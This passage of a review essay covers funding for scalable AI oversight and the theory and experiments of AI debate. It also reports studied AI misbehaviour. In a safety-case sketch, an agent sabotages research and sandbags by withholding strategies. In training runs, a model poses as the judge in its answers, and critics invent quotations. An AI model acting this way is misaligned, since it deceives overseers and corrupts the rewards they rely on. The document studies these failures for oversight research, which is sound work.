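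Ten of the awards give some idea of the portfolio. The institute itself described three. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four awards to Canadian researchers, each worth 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is one of the programme's backers. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers another two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, announced one.

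The table sorts these awards by what the researchers set out to build. An award counts as a general protocol if it would help a person or model judge AI work under rules that don't depend on the subject, and as a domain-specific tool if it would help them judge one kind of AI work. The table lists everything else as "neither", including theory, training methods and tests for misbehaviour, even where the results might later help with oversight.

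| Project | Aim | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | General protocol |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Design rules and incentives around deployed AI systems | Neither |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Make the outcome of training more predictable | Neither |
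| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Model how training can produce a dangerous system | Neither |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | Find out what data would capture people's honest preferences | Neither |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Study models' ability to detect that they are under test | Neither |
| Game-theoretic guarantees (Jin) | Limit misbehaviour when several AI agents work together | Neither |
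| Online fine-tuning (Kong) | Establish whether corrective training is a trustworthy safeguard | Neither |
| Simulated physics data (Kahn) | Test theories of how models learn and generalise | Neither |
| Rare event risks (Jiang) | Estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing | Neither |

Some of these classifications were close calls, but no reasonable version of the rule would classify any of the projects as a domain-specific tool. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is also building a component that tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. This overlaps with what a claim checker does, though LawZero's aim is to stop a model from absorbing falsehoods and bad habits. The projects by Jin and by Bergemann and Morris concern rules that would apply to AI systems working on any task, so a looser definition would count them as general protocols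 and raise the total from one to three. Kahn's project uses data from a single field, but only because simulated physics has known answers against which to test a theory of learning.

The ten awards are a small, non-random sample of the 60, because the institute chose three to show the range of the portfolio and universities publicised the rest. The other 50 may well include more protocol research, since many of the call's questions were about debate. Still, most of the ten are not oversight research of either kind. If the rest of the portfolio is similar, counting the full £27 million as the British government's investment in scalable oversight would overstate that investment several times over.

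The programme has not become a regular source of money either. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the institute said on its page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The same page describes the £27 million as already awarded in the first round, which suggests little was left for a second.

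### Money for particular fields

The clearest public grant for a domain-specific oversight tool came from a Canadian programme that wasn't specifically about oversight. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects that each received 100,000 Canadian dollars in federal government funding for one year. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo are using their grant to help software engineers understand and control AI systems that write code. They planned to interview practitioners, design interfaces with them and test the results. Under the rule above, this is a domain-specific tool, although it focuses more on how engineers work with AI systems than on finding bugs automatically.

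Alán Aspuru-Guzik's project on self-driving chemistry laboratories is a looser fit. He is combining a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a team of AI systems that watch for danger, and a digital copy of the laboratory that monitors conditions. These would show whether the laboratory is running safely, but not necessarily whether its chemistry is correct.

The same round funded Gillian Hadfield's project, which uses debate to assess and improve how AI agents reason about norms when people hold different values and rely on institutions to reconcile them. Her debate rules are general, but she applies them to questions that may have no single right answer for the judge to find, which most debate research avoids. This small programme therefore funded a general protocol, a domain-specific tool and a borderline case, with grants of equal size.

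Other funders have organised grants around particular fields without funding oversight tools for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund with calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers 11 awards worth more than $5 million in total. One went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting a class of protein-based biological threats, and another to the consultancy Faculty AI for automated attacks that probe models for biosecurity risks. These fields were chosen because AI might do damage in them, rather than because people need help judging work in them. The award closest to scalable oversight went to the Institute for Decentralized AI for general work on overseeing networks of AI agents.

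Britain's smaller schemes follow the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI-related disruption. The institute's separate Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects including cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Either scheme might benefit a hospital, but probably wouldn't help a doctor check an AI system's summary of a drug trial.

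Among public funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that funds high-risk research, comes closest to funding proof checkers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in its Safeguarded AI programme that work on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and category theory (a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together). ARIA also funds teams that study how such systems would fit into society. The programme is neither purely general nor purely domain-specific, because the same mathematics applies in every field but somebody has to write a new specification for each use.

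### Why funders haven't asked for domain-specific tools

None of these funders explains why it left out a category for tools such as code reviewers and claim checkers, but the wording of their calls suggests some reasons.

The most important pattern in these requests is probably that safety funders worry more about AI systems that do harm on purpose than about ones that make mistakes. In its section on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy asked for cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to rule out. It excluded cases where a model merely hallucinates, misunderstands or gets something wrong, because it expected these failures to go away as models improve. It applied the same preference, less strictly, to research on backdoors and on making models more robust. Code reviewers and claim checkers are mostly used to catch ordinary errors, so on this view they address a problem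 that will go away without them.

That reasoning is only partly convincing. A bug that a model plants deliberately can be identical to one it writes by accident, so a reviewer that catches accidental bugs will presumably catch some deliberate ones. More capable models also get harder tasks, where people have more trouble spotting their remaining mistakes. The argument is stronger against tools that nobody has tested on a model trying to evade them, and a control evaluation could provide that test.

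Funders also want to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page states this expectation for the Challenge Fund. An academic proposal for a general-purpose code reviewer would have trouble meeting it, since OpenAI already runs one for its customers. Proposals for tools in fields with fewer paying users may not have this problem.

Grant size also limits what research teams can do. No university team could build a code reviewer into a leading model, as OpenAI did, for £1 million. A grant of that size goes much further on a proof about debate, or on an experiment with existing models and a few dozen judges. It would also pay for a careful study of whether a claim checker helps its users, but funders did not ask for one in any of the three large calls.

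## Why would one debate protocol work in every domain?

The best reason to expect debate to work in any field is a mathematical argument that is not specific to any field. According to this argument, two AI systems that argue well can lead a judge to the right answer on questions far beyond the judge's own ability, while the judge checks only one small step. Much of the theoretical work since 2018 has been about the argument's assumptions, and whether some of them hold depends on the subject of the question.

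### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the developer trains both to win.

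Alice and Bob may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. The developer needs the debates only for training, and afterwards the model can answer questions directly.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge hears about the passport but not about the beaches or the weather. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. If both debaters choose their best moves, the result is good evidence of who would have won if they had explored the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner who watches two professionals play one game of Go can tell who won by counting the score, and can guess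 who is the better player.

All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

### Finding one wrong line

Suppose Alice adds up eight invoices and reports a total of £890, but the right total is £790. The judge can do simple sums but has time to look at only one invoice. Whenever Bob disputes a figure, Alice has to split it into two parts.

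| Round | Alice's figures | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4: £455. Invoices 5–8: £435 | Invoices 5–8 |
| 2 | Invoices 5–6: £155. Invoices 7–8: £280 | Invoices 7–8 |
| 3 | Invoice 7: £250. Invoice 8: £30 | Invoice 7 |

In each round the judge checks that Alice's two figures add up to the one in dispute. After the last round the judge looks at invoice 7, which is for £150, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra £100 elsewhere, but when two parts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. If she had reported £790 and split it honestly, Bob would have found nothing to dispute. Each round halves the number of invoices left to search, so a million invoices would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still look at only one.

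Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below a huge number. At the end, the judge tests whether a single number is prime. The sub-claims could also be steps in a proof or findings in a drug trial. The procedure only requires that a claim can be divided into parts and that the judge can check the smallest ones.

### How much further a judge can reach

Irving and colleagues' theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program whose running time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the question. If the program reads one AI system's answer and supporting evidence, it can settle the questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. A large sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. If the program judges a debate with many rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer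 could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Debate can settle more questions than a single argument can because the debaters reply to each other. When only Alice speaks, the judge learns whether any statement supports her answer, but when Bob can respond, the judge learns whether she has a statement that survives every possible response. Each further round adds another such layer, and questions with many layers cover all of PSPACE. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go with a capped number of moves.

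The judge can also decide a debate by reading very little of it, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's cross-examination protocol, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, so a calculation with a million steps needs about 23. The paper proves that, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

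These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake. The judge also knows exactly how the steps of the calculation fit together, but a person judging an argument about a drug trial has no such exact knowledge of its steps. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and I think they're right, because the results show that a weak judge is not in principle a barrier to overseeing a strong system but leave open whether people are good enough judges.

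### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob wins the invoice debate because he can add up the invoices himself and see which half is wrong. In harder cases he may know that Alice's answer is false without being able to tell where her argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and had no remedy for them.

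The standard example is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the candidates for its smaller factor into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of her 100 statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and Alice may not know either. If he guesses, he will probably choose a true statement and lose.

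Changing how the judge treats such arguments doesn't solve the problem. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, she can win by obfuscating. If Bob can win just by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat honest arguments too.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, but Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. For a change to a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version a person could check may be far too long to write down, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

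### Making the opponent estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the splitting and changed Bob's job. Alice (the prover) divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true, without having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. Alice earns points if Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, because they conflict with either his estimates in the next round or the judge's final check.

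In the factoring example, Bob says that each range has a 1% chance of containing the factor and that one of them certainly does. Alice can't find the factor, so she can't show that any of his numbers is unreasonable. Whichever range she picks, Bob is probably off by only one percentage point, so her obfuscated argument now earns her almost nothing.

For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer all her sub-claims, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is.

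Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. The majority would disappear if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, were wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with 99 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 99, because about a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong.

If Alice has only delicate arguments, the protocol rejects them, including the sound ones. This makes it less useful but not less safe, since a good Bob can still beat a false claim. The protocol therefore suits some subjects better than others. Evidence in medicine or social science often comes from many overlapping sources, whereas one wrong line can invalidate a mathematical proof. Software is somewhere in between, because Alice would need enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts any one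 of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Even one of the most general protocols available might therefore rely partly on a domain-specific tool.

The proof has other limits. It shows that Bob can compete with his opponent on average over many questions, which may be enough for training but does not guarantee the right verdict on any particular question. Its bound on Bob's computing also grows very fast with the number of sub-claims per split, by a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims. Finally, the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to find him, because its construction uses the correct answers at every step. Whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob is an empirical question.

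An earlier version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Challenging delicate arguments directly

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen later designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true.

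Bob can then either show that the argument is too delicate, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a part at random for further debate, with odds that depend on how much each part matters to the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which parts are false.

Suppose again that Alice says two-thirds of the published papers support her claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable must then be miscounted, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking a paper at random from those she counts. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can therefore reject the argument as too delicate.

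This protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and Alice must still be able to answer her own sub-claims.

With *d* levels of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, so the debate may have to be repeated many times. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 debates, each ending in a check by the judge, to be 95% sure of catching the lie. This is still far less work than checking everything, since five levels of splitting into 99 sub-claims produce about 9.5 billion of them. But the saving depends on the argument. The invoice total is wrong if any invoice is wrong, so each split into two has a ρ of 2. Three levels then give 2³ = 8, which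 makes random picking no better than checking all eight invoices.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of problem if it can use human judgment only through questions and answers. Better rules alone therefore won't be enough, and either debaters would have to find sturdier arguments or researchers would have to use something they know about how people judge.

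Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, based on the 2023 protocol, a debater can slant its reports slightly without hurting its chances of winning. The information this slant conveys about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For instance, a debater arguing that a drug works might consistently choose true evidence that makes one manufacturer look good.

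### From a protocol to a safety case

A good protocol is only one part of an argument that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what the rest might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

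The sketch has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly correct, the agent stays mostly correct in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. The table divides the first two into their main parts. Buhl and colleagues wrote for a single domain and did not ask what would carry over to others, but that is fairly easy to work out from the evidence they call for.

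| Link in the chain | Evidence needed | In a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play well | Mathematical proof | Carries over |
| Training has produced such debaters | Training results and a guarantee that the model explored its best strategies | Must be shown again |
| A short debate gives the same result as an exhaustive one | Mathematical proof, if arguments are stable | Proof carries over, stability must be shown again |
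| An exhaustive debate would reach the truth | Tests of the judges, and reasons to think debate suits the subject | Must be shown again |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the agent's real work | Must be shown again |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of what the agent could do | Must be shown again |

The links that carry over to other domains are the ones mathematicians can prove. They are valuable because each has to be proved only once, but they are a minority of the links in the chain.

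Exploration is the largest gap. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater could hold back a counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Training would appear to have finished while the model was still performing below its ability. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out, including further training of Bob against a fixed Alice, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. A general technique may eventually exist, but a developer would still have to apply it to the strategies available in each new field.

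A model that debates honestly about familiar questions may behave differently on questions its training data didn't cover. The sketch proposes to handle this by continuing debate and retraining on the agent's answers and actions while it is in use. That works only if a few mistakes between updates do little damage. This may be true of research in a sealed data centre, but not of a hospital, where a single wrong dose could kill a patient.

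*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a finished system at the point of deployment. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it includes training during use, but its hazard analysis applies to one very unusual workplace.

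Judge quality may be the hardest part of the argument to re-establish in a new domain. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can exploit systematic ones. A judge might also miss a debater using a term in different senses across sub-claims, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Buhl and colleagues restricted their sketch to AI research and excluded value judgments, partly because they expected less systematic bias there. Even so, they worried that good research taste might be hard to defend step by step.

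They suggest testing judges on debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but warn that the results may not hold in fields where nobody can check the answers. A lab that wanted to use debate on summaries of drug trials would therefore need test debates about drug trials, with questions whose answers it already knew and judges like those it planned to use. Preparing these debates would probably take much of the same data and medical expertise as building a claim checker for the field.

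## On which tasks does debate help a weaker judge?

Debate has helped judges most reliably when the debaters could read material that the judge could not. When debaters and judge had the same material, results have ranged from large gains to losses, and researchers have only recently proposed an explanation for the difference.

### When the judge cannot read the source

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Students from New York University's debating team debated hard questions about science fiction stories of around 6,000 tokens, each question with one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

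Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled them in 40% of cases. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, debate lost its advantage (78% accuracy, against 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted less of the story, often repeated its quotations, and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers.

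In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made language models much better at debating the same kind of stories. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Judge | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

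An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between an AI judge with no help and one with full access. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. On these stories, at least, persuasive skill helped the honest side more, as the theory of debate requires.

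The judges depended heavily on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. They expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

A judge who hasn't read the story has to find the relevant passages and then work out what they show. Debaters find the passages for the judge by quoting them, so a high score may mostly reflect good retrieval. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2024 study of nine tasks by giving some judges the full article and no debate. Every judge model, even the weakest, did best with the full article, so on those tasks the judges mainly lacked the text.

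Retrieval can't fully explain why debate helps. In the New York experiment, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% versus 3.5%), yet the judges they advised made more mistakes. An opponent seems to help by picking out the passages that matter.

The value of this evidence depends on the work being overseen. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York researchers explains that the judge who can't see the story stands in for a non-expert. That judge is a reasonable stand-in for someone who must approve a change to payment software without having seen most of the code, but a poor one for someone who has read a whole proof and can't follow it. Where the judge only needs the right passage from a known document, a claim checker might find it with less effort than a debate, but none of these experiments compared the two.

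### When the judge sees everything

In six of the nine tasks in the 2024 study, the judge had the same information as the debaters, both played by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the one task of these six that included images, debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer alone. On the other five, which used only text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the benefit of debate depended on which model was judging.

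| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from arguments it could have produced itself. The other two judges resemble the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and only one of them clearly benefited. The results may also be weak because developers train models to answer questions directly, so the models are unfamiliar with judging debates.

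When the AI system could choose its own side, debate changed the kind of mistakes judges made, which average accuracy doesn't show. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. A developer might accept that tradeoff in training, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

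### Code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate succeeds and when it fails if no information is hidden from the judge. It uses 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

In this version of debate, a strong model called the proposer answers the problem and defends its answer. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Because the critic can agree, neither role requires the model to argue for something it judges false. A weaker judge reads both arguments and decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

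They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

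The table gives the gains in points, each worth 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves rather than only summarising what the other models said.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
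| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and they consider the lower figure more reliable. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of 3 to 5 points.

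Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it could quote a critic.

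Whether debate helped depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. A common argument for critique is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but this doesn't explain where debate helped. Every model in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in pairings where debate didn't help.

The condition also shows that the judge contributed little. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. A lab could have got labels of about the same quality from the critic's verdicts alone. It would still want a judge if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would catch a dishonest critic.

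Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so these results don't show which part matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which could explain their success instead.

A further test on the code problems supports the hypothesis but makes debate look less useful. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. Using the simpler instructions as well reduced it to 1.9, which could be chance. The scores after debate hardly changed in any of these runs. The gain shrank because the stronger judge was better at assessing the answer without a critic.

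Testing debate in a new field also requires an unusually accurate answer key. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate appeared to do serious harm. Judges approved 90% of the programs that the tests marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The group traced the problem to errors in the tasks and tests. For example, one task described a range of dates that included both ends, such as 1 to 10 January, but its test was written for nine dates instead of ten. The debaters correctly argued for ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked them all wrong. An automated review that used the debates as evidence flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. If a popular benchmark has this many faults, a new set of questions about drug trials would need very careful checking.

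### One critique or a full debate

Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to the score. Earlier studies had similar results. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions didn't improve their accuracy.

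So on these tasks a lab can get most of the benefit of debate from one answer, one independent critique and a judge. The second opinion has to be a critique. On the code problems, when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant instead of a critic, the judge's score didn't improve significantly in one pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the other.

If a critic helps only when it beats the judge, debate is very close to the specialised critics that developers build for particular fields. Training a critic on a field's typical errors, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT for code, is a direct way to meet that condition. The general rules of debate contribute little beyond a second opinion, so for debate to help in a new field, the critic's skill has to carry over.

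A lab would need to build a specialised critic only for fields where a general one fails. The critics in this study were ordinary language models with instructions, and three of the five were good enough. A lab could find out with little effort where a general model suffices by comparing critic and judge on a sample of problems with known answers, which is roughly the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend.

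The case for stopping at one critique is weaker if the judge is very limited. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments used debate to set the rewards during training on maths problems. In some runs, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Letting the proposer answer the critic kept this judge reliable for longer, and accuracy nearly matched that of a normal judge with a single critique. The extra turn made no difference for the normal judge. Longer debates may also be more useful for arguments too long for the judge to check in one go, which is the situation the theory describes, but neither group tested them on such arguments.

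### What changes when debaters learn from the judge

Most of these experiments measure how well a judge does with models that were not trained to win debates. Training gives models thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In the 2026 maths experiments, a model trained without an opponent learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The model did not learn to do this when it trained with a critic.

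The critic has to learn alongside the model being trained. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used an existing model as a fixed critic, and the results were no better than training without a critic. Presumably the model being trained soon learned what the critic would miss. A ready-made specialised critic may therefore work well for checking finished work but still fail as a source of rewards, unless the developer keeps training it.

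Training can also make critics less honest. The researchers describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy on maths problems rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the researchers' own runs with the handicapped judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question.

They then trained a critic with two different rewards. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge resisted changing its verdict or was inconsistent. This fits the condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed. A better critic is of limited use if the judge can't recognise a good criticism, so a developer may have to improve both.

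Evidence from reading tasks is more encouraging. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a follow-up project led by Samuel Arnesen trained a Llama model to win debates about stories and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. But the judge couldn't see the story, so the same doubts about retrieval apply.

### People and AI models as judges

Many of these studies use an AI model as the judge because it is much cheaper than recruiting people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose a statement,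 read the debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

The table shows the results for people and for AI models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
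| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is encouraging but less solid than the paper's title suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups of that size, a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance, and so is the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. Debate did correct more people in the study than it misled. Participants who were asked about a related subtopic instead of the one debated scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

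Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works mainly by giving judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from debate and could still be misled by it. The results on hidden stories also fit this explanation.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told AI judges to hold the same true or false beliefs as the people. Those judges started at around 50%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, but made little difference to the other three commercial models. These judges are an imperfect substitute for people, because a model told to believe something may not respond to evidence as a person with that belief would.

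*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found AI judges more accurate than people. It used debates about COVID-19, on which many people have strong opinions. Debate raised human accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

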